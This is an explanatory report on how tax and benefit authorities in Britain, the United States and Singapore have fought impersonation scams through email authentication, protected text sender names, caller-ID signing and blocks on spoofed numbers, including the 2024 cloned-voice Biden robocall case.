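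Scammers now claim less often that a person's Social Security number has been suspended. In spring 2026, 12 per cent of reports on the form mentioned the number, down from 41 per cent in the summer of 2023, while 81 per cent mentioned a problem with the person's online Social Security account or direct deposit details. Many approaches now come by email. SSA OIG's *Quarterly Scam Update* (2026) for the preceding winter describes the inspector general's February 2026 warning about a surge in messages that offered a link to the recipient's "Social Security statement". Blocking phone numbers does not stop these emails, and that spring the office met three large email providers to discuss better filters.

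## How the British tax authority protected its email, texts and phone numbers

Closing one channel to impersonators leaves the others open, a problem that HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) faced before the Social Security Administration did. HMRC protected its email domain in 2016, its sender name on texts in 2017 and its main helpline numbers in 2019. Its counts of scam reports run from 2016 to 2026, long enough to see what followed each reform.

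### Rejecting forged email

An email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers send undeliverable messages back to the return address, which readers seldom see. Mail programs display the From line. A criminal can write anything in either, so a fake tax refund offer sent from a rented server can have a From line ending in hmrc.gov.uk. DMARC catches this forgery by combining two older checks.

One check uses a standard called SPF (Sender Policy Framework), under which a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The list is in the domain name system, the public directory where computers look up internet addresses, and only the domain's owner can change it. When a message arrives, the receiving server checks whether the server that delivered it is on the list for the domain in the return address.

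The other check, DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), covers the message itself. The owner's servers use a secret key to compute a signature from the text and some header lines, including the From line. They attach it to the message, along with the name of the signing domain. The receiving server tests the signature with a matching public key, which the owner publishes in the same directory. The test fails if the sender did not hold the secret key or if anyone altered the signed parts on the way.

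A criminal can pass both checks by using a newly registered domain in the return address and the signature, and still write hmrc.gov.uk in the From line. DMARC therefore requires at least one check to succeed for a domain that matches the From line. The refund offer fails because the rented server is not on HMRC's list and the criminal does not have HMRC's key. The receiving server then looks up whether the domain's owner wants failed mail delivered anyway, treated as spam or rejected.

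Domain owners usually start by letting mail that fails the check be delivered. Receiving servers send them reports on who is using their domain, and these reveal genuine senders they forgot to list, such as a contractor who emails reminders. An agency that started with rejection could falsely block its own mail before any citizen saw it.

HMRC adopted DMARC in November 2016 and had blocked more than half a billion emails by 2019, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology. HMRC still gave the figure as 500 million in January 2022, either because it had stopped updating the number or because forgers had largely given up on the domain once their mail stopped arriving.

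People still received fake HMRC emails because DMARC protects only the exact domain. The public sent HMRC 921,900 scam reports in 2016–17 and 782,982 in 2017–18, a fall of 15 per cent, according to FF News' *HMRC customers plagued with 2.6 million phishing and phone scams*, which used data released under freedom of information law. Three-quarters of the reports over three years were about tax rebates.

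The same data include a better measure of harm, the number of people who told HMRC they had disclosed personal financial details. It was 10,647 in 2016–17 and 8,145 in the next two years combined, so the yearly rate fell by about 60 per cent. The timing fits both the email reform and the text message reform that followed it.

### Protecting the name on a text

There were fewer scam texts than scam emails, but HMRC reckoned that people were nine times more likely to fall for the texts, partly because many showed "HMRC" as the sender. In April 2017 it began a pilot with phone companies that identified texts whose sender name falsely suggested HMRC and blocked them before delivery.

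Reports about those sender names fell by 90 per cent. Reports of all malicious texts fell less, from over 5,000 in March 2017 to under 1,000 in December. The Mobile Ecosystem Forum, a trade body, built on the pilot to set up a registry of protected sender names that other organisations could use.

The drop in text reports did not last. The December 2017 count was a fifth of the March figure, but the 2018–19 total was about half that of 2016–17, according to FF News. In January 2021 alone HMRC received 26,643 text reports, five times as many as in the month before the pilot. The block covers only the sender name, so a criminal can still send "HMRC: you are due a refund" from an ordinary mobile number.

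### Blocking the helpline numbers

Fraudsters were also making calls that displayed HMRC's real helpline numbers, many of which begin with 0300. As with the IRS helpline, people who looked up the number found it was genuine. In April 2019 HMRC, the phone industry and the communications regulator, Ofcom, introduced controls on the most used helpline numbers, the first of their kind for a British government department. HMRC did not explain the method, but the protected numbers only receive calls, which is the condition for putting a number on a Do Not Originate list.

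HMRC announced that spoofing of the protected numbers had fallen to zero and that total scam reports were 25 per cent lower than in the previous month. The fall to zero shows that the block worked, but the 25 per cent drop is weaker evidence because it compares only two months in a series that had been growing very fast. Freedom of information data in *HMRC-branded phishing scams up 87% in a year* (Faith, 2021) extend the series for two years after the controls.

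| Financial year | Phone reports | Text reports | Email reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 407 | not given | not given | 921,900 |
| 2017–18 | 7,778 | not given | not given | 782,982 |
| 2018–19 | 104,774 | not given | not given | 897,649 |
| 2019–20 | 203,362 | 67,497 | 301,170 | about 570,000 |
| 2020–21 | 336,767 | 102,562 | 630,193 | about 1.07 million |

Reports of suspicious calls almost doubled in the year after the controls began, and rose by another two-thirds the year after that. Part of the increase may come from easier reporting, since HMRC asked people in 2019 to email it the details of such calls and had an online form by January 2022. Even so, such a large increase makes it unlikely that blocking the helpline numbers reduced scam calls for long.

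### Did the criminals move?

When HMRC announced the results of the text pilot, its director of customer services, Angela MacDonald, said that fraudsters were turning to texts as email and website scams became less effective. Reports of phone scams then rose sharply in the year that HMRC protected its sender name. After HMRC protected its helpline numbers, fraudsters called from other numbers. Fake HMRC calls now commonly come from withheld or mobile numbers, according to Which?'s *Tax scams*.

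The 2019–20 figures suggest that criminals were moving from other channels to the phone, as phone reports nearly doubled while total reports fell by more than a third. In 2020–21, reports of emails, texts and calls all rose, and email reports more than doubled. A change of channel alone would not explain this, so HMRC was also facing more fraud overall. Some of the callers may have moved over from the IRS scam. British phone reports began to climb just after the October 2016 raids near Mumbai, though only the dates suggest a connection.

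A block can still be useful when criminals switch to another method, because that method may work less well. A caller who can't show the helpline number loses the detail that convinced people who looked it up. Report counts can't measure this effect, since a weak scam call and a convincing one each produce one report. The number of people who disclosed their details could measure it, but the published figures stop in 2018–19, before the phone controls began.

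### The peak of March 2021 and the arrests in Delhi

HMRC published monthly figures for 2021:

| 2021 | Phone | Text | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 33,053 | 26,643 | 46,210 |
| February | 43,992 | 12,593 | 38,505 |
| March | 79,477 | 6,308 | 42,425 |
| April | 66,819 | 1,988 | 33,380 |
| May | 32,129 | 1,839 | 11,677 |
| June | 18,109 | 1,122 | 14,748 |
| July | 12,037 | 757 | 16,953 |
| August | 3,269 | 723 | 18,691 |
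| September | 2,272 | 366 | 12,422 |
| October | 1,803 | 530 | 4,639 |
| November | 1,278 | 777 | 6,307 |
| December | 2,491 | 717 | 3,737 |

Monthly phone reports peaked in March 2021, almost two years after the helpline controls, and fell 97 per cent by December. They had already dropped 60 per cent by May. In June, Indian police arrested 51 people at two call centres in Delhi dedicated to HMRC scams. If the arrests caused all of the decline after May, they would account for 38 per cent of the total fall.

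The arrests may not account for even that much. Reports of IRS scams collapsed within a week of the Mumbai raids, but reports to HMRC did not fall so abruptly. HMRC still received 12,037 phone reports in July, and the steepest monthly drop came in August. The arrests may have prevented a recovery or scared off other callers, but they can't have started the decline. HMRC doesn't date all the arrests and closures the Indian authorities made in 2021, so there may have been an earlier raid.

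HMRC credited its own teams and technology, as well as public awareness. Its removal of phone numbers is an unlikely cause, because reports reached their record in the year to April 2021, when HMRC had more than 3,000 malicious numbers removed. Awareness is a weak explanation too, as it was for the American scams.

The pandemic could explain some of the fall in calls. Delhi went into lockdown on 19 April 2021, which would have made it harder to staff a call centre. HMRC received only 425 phone reports in April 2020, when India was under a national lockdown, against an average of about 17,000 a month in the financial year just ended. HMRC does not offer this explanation. Lockdowns also can't explain why the calls did not return after Delhi reopened, though the arrests there might.

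Complaints about Social Security calls in the United States also fell steeply that spring. The American measures against gateway carriers and the British controls each affected only calls to their own country, so two declines in the same months are some evidence of a common cause among the callers, many of whom worked in India. This slightly weakens the case that the measures against carriers caused the American decline, though both causes could have contributed.

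Phone reports to HMRC rose again after the low numbers at the end of 2021, reaching 3,995 in January 2022. Which?'s *HMRC warns self-assessment taxpayers to watch out for scams* gives a total of 55,386 for the year to August 2022, which implies an average of about 6,200 a month from February to August. That average was two and a half times the December 2021 figure but less than a tenth of the March 2021 peak.

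### The count from 2022 to 2026

HMRC's later announcements mostly give a single total covering all channels. The figures below come from its press releases, including *Warning to Self Assessment customers as scam referrals exceed 200,000*, *Scams warning as Self Assessment deadline loom* and *Scams warning as Self Assessment customers targeted*. Those for the latest year come from 4ni's *HMRC Warns Of Self Assessment Scams* (2026).

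| Twelve months to | Reports, all channels |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | over 1,154,300 |
| December 2021 | 670,793 |
| January 2023 | 181,873 |
| October 2023 | 123,596 |
| January 2024 | 207,800 |
| October 2024 | 144,298 |
| July 2025 | over 170,000 |
| October 2026 | 95,340 |

The long-term decline is clear, since the latest total is 92 per cent below that of the year to April 2021. The changes in between are much less certain. The years to October 2023 and to January 2024 share nine months, yet their totals differ by 84,000, so HMRC was almost certainly counting different things. HMRC reported a rise of 16.7 per cent in the year to October 2024. But *HMRC gets almost 300,000 phishing reports in two years* (Think Digital Partners, 2025), which uses figures collected by the security company Bridewell, shows email reports falling by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2024, from 148,909 to 96,252,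 while text reports rose from 4,086 to 5,974. A rise in phone reports might explain the difference, but neither source includes phone figures.

Of the 95,340 reports in the latest year, 48,119, or about half, involved someone impersonating HMRC. In 2021 HMRC classed nine in ten of its reports as tax scams. If the two labels mean roughly the same thing, reports of HMRC impersonation have fallen by 92 per cent, from 600,786 to 48,119. The most recent decline is also steep. According to HMRC's *4,800 Self Assessment scams reported*, it received more than 135,500 reports in ten months of 2025, a yearly rate about 70 per cent higher than the latest total.

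Cloned and synthetic voices became cheap in these years, but reports to HMRC did not surge as complaints to the FBI did. This is only weak reassurance, because HMRC's recent totals don't separate calls from emails and, like the FBI's, miss the fakes that nobody suspected. The number of reports also depends on whether people know where to send them. An email address that HMRC opened in November 2025 for suspicious activity on social media had received three reports by the following July, according to Professional Adviser's *HMRC social media scam report email used just three times* (2026).

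Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask people directly instead of waiting for them to report. In Ofcom's surveys, the share of landline users who had received a suspicious call in the previous three months fell from 53 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2026. The share of mobile users fell from 40 to 32 per cent over the same period. The questions cover every kind of scam, but the results support a real decline in calls.

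Scammers still base their scams on HMRC's real work. Pensioners with incomes above £35,000 must repay their 2025 winter fuel payment, a state contribution to heating costs, and HMRC expects to recover it from about 2 million people, mostly through the tax system. By April 2026 it had received more than 25,000 reports of scams on this theme, according to *Over 25,000 winter fuel payment scam referrals made to HMRC* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. HMRC never announces a refund by email, text or phone, so anyone who knows this rule can reject such a message without checking who sent it. But HMRC can't tell people that every message about repaying the winter fuel payment is fake.

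### Ofcom's 2026 rules on texts

The registry of sender names relied on the companies that carry business texts. Organisations hand their texts to aggregators, firms that collect messages in bulk and pass them to the mobile networks, often through other aggregators. At least 500 firms were passing texts to the top tier of aggregators in February 2025, according to Ofcom's *Combatting mobile messaging scams* (2026). A criminal turned away by most of these firms could still send texts through one that did not check.

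Ofcom published binding rules in July 2026. From 15 July 2027, operators and aggregators must verify who their business customers are and compare the sender name each customer wants with what they know about that customer. Ofcom's *New rules to thwart text message scammers and protect consumers and businesses* (2026) gives the example of a supposed hairdresser that sends parcel delivery messages. Firms must also have a policy on protected names and generic ones such as "customer service", monitor their customers' traffic and investigate reports of fraud.

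Many scam texts from ordinary numbers come from SIM farms, devices that hold tens or hundreds of SIM cards. In April 2026, Parliament banned possessing or supplying SIM farms without a legitimate reason. From 18 January 2027, separate rules will require operators to limit how many texts a pay-as-you-go SIM can send, block numbers that scammers use, and stop messages that contain links or phone numbers known from scam reports. These rules close the route around the 2017 reform more directly than protecting a name could. They do not cover WhatsApp or iMessage, and SMS blasters, fake phone masts that send texts straight to nearby phones, bypass the networks' filters.

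The networks already block at least 600 million suspected scam texts a year. If one in a thousand of those blocks were a mistake, 600,000 genuine texts would be lost. Ofcom had proposed requiring firms to ensure that legitimate messages are delivered, but its final rules require them only to identify, monitor and correct wrongful blocks. It also dropped a plan to make them tell senders when they block certain messages. Phone users may challenge a block, but someone who never receives an appointment reminder has no reason to suspect that it was blocked.

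### Foreign calls that show British mobile numbers

Ofcom's other measure addresses a gap in its earlier guidance. Since January 2025 phone companies have had to block most calls from abroad that display a British landline number. BT stopped up to a million calls a day in the first month after it voluntarily began blocking them, according to The Independent's *Millions of calls from abroad to be blocked under new crackdown*. The guidance exempted calls that show a British mobile number, starting +447, because the caller may be a British customer on holiday.

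Some phone companies told the regulator that scammers might be replacing spoofed landline numbers with spoofed mobile ones, according to Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026). British mobile networks carried about six times as many calls from abroad showing a +447 number as they knew to be genuine. The rest include some legitimate calls, such as those from internet services that rent out British mobile numbers, and Ofcom cannot reliably separate them from the spoofed ones.

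The networks can verify a roaming customer on 4G or 5G, because the call passes through the customer's home network in Britain. A call from an older mobile network or a fixed line may reach Britain through a company that cannot check the number. Ofcom considered having operators route all roaming calls through the home network, but rejected this as too costly for the protection it would add. It also decided against signed caller ID. Instead, from 15 July 2027, the first British company to receive an unverified call of this kind should withhold the number from the recipient.

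In Ofcom's February 2026 survey, 24 per cent of phone users said they were likely to answer an unrecognised British mobile number, 17 per cent a withheld number and 8 per cent an unrecognised foreign one. This suggests that a scammer whose spoofed number is withheld would reach fewer people, but still about twice as many as one who showed a real foreign number. Travellers using older networks will also have their numbers withheld when they call home, and Ofcom reminds the public that withheld calls can be legitimate and important.

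## The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 and signed caller ID

Ofcom's new rules hide doubtful numbers, while American regulators have tried to make phone companies vouch for the numbers their customers display. Under a 2019 law, companies had to introduce signed caller ID on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received thousands of calls in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden. A phone company had signed many of them with the system's highest level of assurance.

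### How a phone company signs a call

The American system for signing caller ID, STIR/SHAKEN, is named after two sets of technical standards. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires American phone companies to follow it, and the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) describes each step.

When a customer places a call, the phone company that puts it on the network creates a small token. The token contains the number the call will display, the company's name, and a letter (A, B or C) showing how much the company knows about the customer. The company signs the token with a secret key and attaches it, along with the location of the matching public key, to the message that sets up the call. Companies along the route pass the token on. The recipient's phone company uses the public key to test the signature. If the test succeeds, it knows which company signed the token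 and that nobody has altered the number since. It can then combine the letter with other information to decide whether to connect, label or block the call.

Only approved companies can sign calls. The Governance Authority sets the conditions for approval, and a company that meets them receives a code. The company presents the code to one of 11 certification authorities, which issue the digital certificates that tie a key to a named company. Certificates expire, so companies have to keep renewing them.

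The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which proposed a fine for the company that signed the fake Biden calls, defines the three levels, known as attestations:

| Level | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number |
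| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as when it passes on a call from abroad |

A company can verify the link to the number in several ways. It may have assigned the number to the customer itself, or it may have evidence, such as a business agreement, that the customer is allowed to use a number another company assigned. A doctor who calls from a mobile and wants the practice's number to appear can therefore still receive an A.

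Signed caller ID resembles the DKIM signatures on HMRC's email, but differs in who holds the key. Only the owner of hmrc.gov.uk can authorise a key that signs for that domain, whereas any approved phone company can sign a call that displays any number, without involving the number's owner. The number's owner also cannot tell other phone companies to reject calls that fail the test, as a domain's owner can do for email through DMARC.

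### How the calls were made

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. He had worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination, but the campaign denied any involvement. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the weekend from emails, text messages and an interview with Kramer.

On the morning of Saturday 20 January, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans. The magician used software from ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, and returned two versions of the recording 75 minutes later. Kramer's father paid him $150. The script opened with a reminder of Tuesday's primary and included "malarkey", which Kramer regarded as Biden's catchphrase. Its instruction to Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" implied that they could not vote in both.

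Kramer wanted the calls to display a New Hampshire area code because he thought people in the state would be more likely to answer. Fortune (2024) reported that he chose the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Biden was not on the primary ballot, and Sullivan was helping to run a write-in campaign for him. Kramer found her number in public campaign finance records. Spoofing it required no technical skill, since he only had to tell the firm that placed the calls to use it.

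That firm was Voice Broadcasting, which plays recorded messages to lists of people. It used the equipment of Life Corp., a company under the same ownership. Life passed at least some of the calls to Lingo Telecom, a phone company based in Michigan, and Lingo put them on the public network. Voice Broadcasting had finished the calls by 7.12 on Sunday evening.

Life told the FCC that 9,581 calls had gone out that day with Sullivan's number on them. Lingo's records showed that it had carried 3,978 of them. Shortly before the FCC published its case in May 2024, Lingo said it had signed 13,235 calls from Life that displayed the number, more than Life's total for the day. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of its calculations. It is not known how many voters stayed home because of the calls.

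Sullivan got the first call from a confused recipient at about 6.17 p.m., and by eight she had received ten more. She called one of the numbers back and reached a woman who said President Biden had called her and who wanted to be taken off the list. The recording had told people to call Sullivan's number to be removed. The woman does not seem to have suspected a fake. But because Kramer had displayed a number he did not control, anyone who called back reached someone who could tell them the truth. Criminals who want money usually avoid this by giving a number they answer themselves, as the IRS and Social Security callers did, but Kramer only needed people to hear the recording.

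### What Lingo vouched for

Lingo gave all 3,978 calls an A. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch, a machine that routes calls, had signed them with an A "inadvertently". In March it said it had verified ownership of the number through its contract with Life.

The contract was a one-page tick-box form that Lingo had drafted and Life had signed in July 2021, just after the deadline for introducing signed caller ID. In it, Life certified that it would identify its customers and had a verified link to the numbers they used. Lingo relied on this form alone to give an A to every call from Life, whatever number the call displayed. The FCC found that the form was no evidence that Life could use Sullivan's number, and that Lingo had shifted the whole duty of checking onto its customer. Lingo maintained that it had followed the regulations and industry standards.

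Under the FCC's definitions, the calls probably deserved a B, because Lingo knew Life but had never checked the number. The FCC argued that the A made other companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. That is reasonable, but a B might have changed little, since a B is normal for legitimate calls and nothing in the case shows that it would have led the voters' phone companies to stop these ones.

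A Do Not Originate list would not have helped either, because Sullivan made calls from her mobile like anyone else.

A careful phone company could also have given an A to a call with the same recording. If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number from Lingo in his own name, Lingo would have known the customer and the number, and the A would have been correct, but voters would still have heard a fake Biden. A phone company that signs a call vouches for the customer's use of the number, not for the speaker's identity or the truth of what the speaker says. Even a correct A would therefore give a citizen no reason to believe that the voice was Biden's.

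Signed caller ID can still make callers easier to find, because each token identifies the company that signed it. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The Industry Traceback Group, which traces illegal calls back from one phone company to the next, identified Lingo by 31 January. A week later, Life's answer to an FCC subpoena led to Kramer. The FCC does not say whether investigators used the signatures or worked through the companies' records.

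### Penalties and an acquittal

On 6 February 2024 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop putting illegal robocalls on the network. It also told other phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours.

Two days later the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls made with an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers generally need the recipient's consent for such calls and must identify themselves. The ruling added little in Kramer's case, because his message was a recording, which the law already covered. It matters more for automated voice agents, which generate each sentence during the call instead of playing a recording.

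The FCC penalized Kramer for the misleading caller ID rather than the cloned voice. Another law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, forbids anyone to display misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the call's content. Kramer did not contest the charge. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it because the conduct was serious. It adopted the $6 million penalty on 26 September 2024.

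Lingo faced a proposed fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 verified calls, and settled for $1 million that August. It also agreed to confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Lingo may now give an A only when it supplied the number itself. This means Life could no longer get an A for Sullivan's mobile, but neither could an honest Lingo customer who displays a number from another company, though the technical standard would allow it.

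New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer separately, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A Belknap County jury acquitted him of all 22 on 13 June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). According to Ramer's Associated Press report, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), prosecutors had alleged that the message suggested people who voted in the primary could not vote in November. Kramer admitted organising the calls but testified that he meant them as a warning about AI. His conduct at the time fits that account poorly. The morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and he accepted responsibility only on 26 February, three days after the magician had gone public.

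The acquittal does not affect the FCC's penalty, which rests on a different law and required no criminal conviction. But it shows that a prosecutor can fail to get a conviction under an ordinary election law even when the defendant admits that a president's voice was cloned.

The FTC completed a rule against impersonating government bodies and businesses on 15 February 2024, and it took effect on 1 April. The rule lets the agency sue people who pose as officials in commercial dealings, seek refunds for their victims and ask courts for civil penalties. The FTC had started work on it in 2021, before the New Hampshire calls. The rule suits the IRS and Social Security scams better than Kramer's call, which sold nothing and asked nobody for money. Like the FCC's penalties, it works only against people American authorities can identify and reach.

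### How many calls arrive signed

A caller ID signature helps only if it arrives with the call. Older parts of the phone network do not use internet technology and cannot carry the token that contains the signature. When a call passes through one of them, the token is lost, even if the companies at both ends use STIR/SHAKEN.

TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls that reach its customers with a signature. That share was 42.8 per cent around the start of 2025, a figure quoted in the FCC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), and 42.7 per cent in March 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026). By August it had reached 54.8 per cent, the highest the company had recorded, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). In the same month 33.8 per cent of calls arrived with an A, 5.7 per cent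 with a B and 8.0 per cent with a C. TransNexus does not explain why these add up to 47.5 per cent rather than 54.8 per cent.

Signing rates vary widely between large and small carriers. Among seven of the largest American carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, 85 per cent of traffic was signed in 2025, and 93 per cent of the signed calls had an A. Among smaller carriers, only 17.5 per cent of traffic was signed. These figures come from TNS (2026), a company that analyses robocalls for carriers. TNS attributes the low rate to smaller carriers' slow move to internet technology and says that criminals hide their calls among those carriers' traffic. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately send calls through old equipment to remove the evidence that they signed them (TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*).

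The FCC says that when a legitimate call loses its signature, companies further along the route may also wrongly label it as spam or block it. A benefit office could have its call correctly signed and still have the citizen's phone company treat it as suspicious. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring companies with older networks to upgrade them or adopt another way of authenticating calls. They would have two years to do so, according to *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* by the Cloud Communications Alliance, an industry group.

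Even a signature that arrives intact is only modest evidence that a call can be trusted. TransNexus classed 1.6 per cent of A-level calls as robocalls in August 2026, against 3.2 per cent of all calls and 7.8 per cent of C-level calls. An A-level call was half as likely to be a robocall as the average call, but A-level calls are so common that, on these figures, they made up about four in ten of the signed robocalls. The ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71 per cent of their calls. Some of those ratings may be correct, since a criminal can rent a number as easily as a business can. The figures cover all robocalls and do not separate out impersonation scams.

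### Verified names and stricter checks

When the tax office calls, a verified number identifies the caller only if the citizen recognises it. In October 2025 the FCC proposed that phone companies that tell a customer's phone that a call has an A-level attestation must also send verified information about who the caller is.

This could help the Social Security staff who can no longer display their office's published number. A verified name could still show that their calls came from the Social Security Administration.

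The name would be only as reliable as the originating company's checks. If a company accepted a customer's word for its name, as Lingo accepted Life's word for its numbers, a criminal could place a signed call that displayed a government agency's name. That would be worse than a spoofed number, which many people have learned to distrust. In comments on the proposal, TNS warned the FCC that criminals look for the companies with the weakest protections.

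The FCC has made two more proposals related to this weakness. In April 2026 it asked for comments on requiring originating companies to verify their customers' identities, keep the records and recheck them later. In May it proposed to write the three attestation levels into its own rules, specify what a company must do before giving each one, and prohibit certain attestations. It also wants closer oversight of the companies that sign calls. All of these were still proposals in May 2026.

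Phone companies and their suppliers disagree about how to transmit callers' names. Several told the FCC in 2025 that they favoured putting verified caller details in the signed information, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. Two trade groups warned that companies' proprietary schemes for displaying names could split the market. If that happened, an agency might have to register with several schemes for everyone to see its name, and a missing name would not be evidence that a call was fake.

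### Why Ofcom decided against it

Ofcom announced its decision on signed caller ID on 1 February 2024, eleven days after the New Hampshire calls. According to its *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024), signing could prevent some scam calls, but Britain should not adopt it "at this time".

The system Ofcom had put out for comment in April 2023 was stricter than the American one. If a call displayed a British number and no company had vouched for it, the recipient's phone company would by default refuse to connect it. This risked blocking genuine calls. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man use British numbers, although Ofcom does not regulate their phone companies. Unless Ofcom made special arrangements, their residents' calls to Britain would have arrived unsigned and been refused, but exempting those calls would have given scammers a way around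 the rule.

Ofcom's main objection concerned calls from abroad. It cannot require foreign companies to sign, so the first British company to handle a foreign call would have to add the equivalent of a C. That rating would identify the company that let the call into Britain but would not show whether the number is genuine. TalkTalk, a British phone company, pointed out that such a call would still reach the victim, and BT added that enforcement could start only after the scammer had made contact. Ofcom had hoped that other countries would adopt compatible systems, but Ireland's regulator had decided against STIR/SHAKEN in 2023, and France reportedly was not enforcing its own deadline.

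Signed caller ID also could not distinguish a British mobile customer on holiday in Spain from a scammer who had spoofed a British mobile number, so Britain would still have needed a separate check on whether the phone was really abroad.

Ofcom also judged that signing would be complex, slow and expensive. The technology works only on internet-based networks, and British companies were still replacing their older networks. An industry group warned that the investment could force some companies that sell phone services to businesses to close, and that small providers would bear heavy costs without a matching benefit. Ofcom concluded that other measures could reduce spoofing sooner. One was the block on foreign calls that display British landline numbers, which Ofcom announced in July 2024 (Comms Council UK's *Ofcom updated CLI Guidance* (2024)). Previously, companies had checked only a second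 number, hidden from the recipient, that networks use to identify where a call came from.

A research team at Warwick University also told Ofcom that the benefit of STIR/SHAKEN was unclear, and that a 2021 paper urging Britain to adopt it needed evidence from its use in North America. The team proposed a challenge-response method instead. Such methods generally send a test that only the real holder of the number should be able to answer, so they do not rely on a phone company to vouch for the caller.

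### The case for signing

Consumer bodies generally supported Ofcom's plan, and the Communications Consumer Panel, which represents phone users, called for strong action against spoofing. Ofcom's own research helps explain the panel's position. In 2022, 60 per cent of landline users and 70 per cent of mobile users said they did not always answer the phone even when they easily could. Most of them said they wanted to avoid marketing, spam or suspicious callers. Blocking foreign calls stops some fake calls, but it does not give people a positive reason to answer genuine ones.

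Tracing is the other strong argument for signing. To trace a scam call in Britain, investigators have to ask each company on the route where it got the call, and some companies keep their records for only a few days. A signed token would immediately identify the company that originated the call or let it into Britain. Ofcom accepted this. The phone companies replied that a better system for sharing records could achieve much the same for less money.

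American supporters defend signing as one measure among several. *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025), from a group of internet-calling companies, describes signing as an important tool that should be made more effective. The FCC has taken the same position, treating the missing signatures and careless A's as faults in how companies use the system. This is a fair answer to the Lingo case, where the technical standard already required a check that Lingo had not made. It is weaker on Ofcom's point about foreign calls, because no American rule can make a company in another country verify its customers.

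The dispute has also been bitter. *Yet More Disinformation Spread about STIR/SHAKEN and the UK*, published by Commsrisk, a trade blog hostile to the system, accuses the system's promoters of misleading claims and Ofcom of favouring it for years until phone companies rebelled. Those companies would have had to pay for signing, which is a reason to be cautious about their cost estimates. Their financial interest does not undermine their point about foreign calls, which the Warwick team also made.

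The two countries' choices partly reflect where their scam calls come from. TalkTalk found that the vast majority of the scam calls it investigated had entered its network from international carriers. Against such calls, signing would be least effective and blocking at the border most effective. British rules require the originating company to make sure that a customer may use the number displayed, but Ofcom acknowledges that without signing, the other companies on the route cannot validate every number. Kramer's calls never crossed a border, and British border checks would not stop similar calls placed through a domestic company as careless as Lingo.

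## Singapore's single government sender name and its limits

In July 2024 Singapore moved almost all government texts to a single sender name, gov.sg, so that people would have only one name to learn. Phone companies there also block foreign calls that imitate local numbers, and the government offers an app and a helpline for checking suspicious contacts. The police have ordered Apple and Google to keep imitations of government names out of their messaging apps. Yet reports of government impersonation scams more than doubled in 2025, while reports of all scams fell by more than a quarter.

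### One name for every agency

Singapore's SMS Sender ID Registry is a national register of text sender names, including those of private senders such as the postal company SingPost. A register protects the names on it, but people still have to know which names are genuine. An official explained in GovInsider's *Inside Singapore's plan to tackle SMS fraud with a single sender ID* that government agencies used to text under their own abbreviations, such as IRAS for the tax authority and CPF for the state savings fund.

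Agencies began switching to gov.sg on 18 June 2024 and had until 1 July to finish, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Launch of gov sg single Sender ID for SMSes from the government* (2024). The government arranged with all phone companies and bulk-text aggregators to stop anyone else from using the name. It made limited exceptions for emergency services and for messages about National Service (compulsory military, police or civil defence service).

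The single name gives people a rule they can apply without knowing anything about the agency. Apart from the exceptions, a text that claims to come from the government but shows any other name or number is fake. The rule covers texts sent from ordinary mobile numbers, like the refund texts that got round HMRC's block.

In June 2024 the government introduced the name in a text to residents. It asked them to keep the text because "messages that appear here are from the government", according to gov.sg's help pages. This advice relies on the message thread, which misled Niamh in Australia, so it is sound only while the government alone can place messages there. The protection seems to have held. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Anti-scam efforts by MDDI* reports that agencies have sent 391 million texts under the name, that criminals have sent none, and that 84 per cent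 of the public recognise it.

A secure sender name can't make up for mistakes in the message. On 1 July 2024 the police used gov.sg to send a genuine scam warning to more than 7,000 people but addressed them by the wrong names. The home affairs minister confirmed this in a parliamentary reply, reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Reasons That Wrong Recipient Names Were Sent Out* (2024). Many people would treat a wrong name as a sign of fraud, so some recipients may have dismissed the warning.

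### Orders to Apple and Google

The safeguards around gov.sg cover SMS, the text service that phone companies run. They don't cover the messages that Apple's iMessage and Google Messages carry over the internet, which phones show alongside SMS. Agencies don't use gov.sg to send internet messages, but people could easily mistake one from an account called "gov.sg" for an official message.

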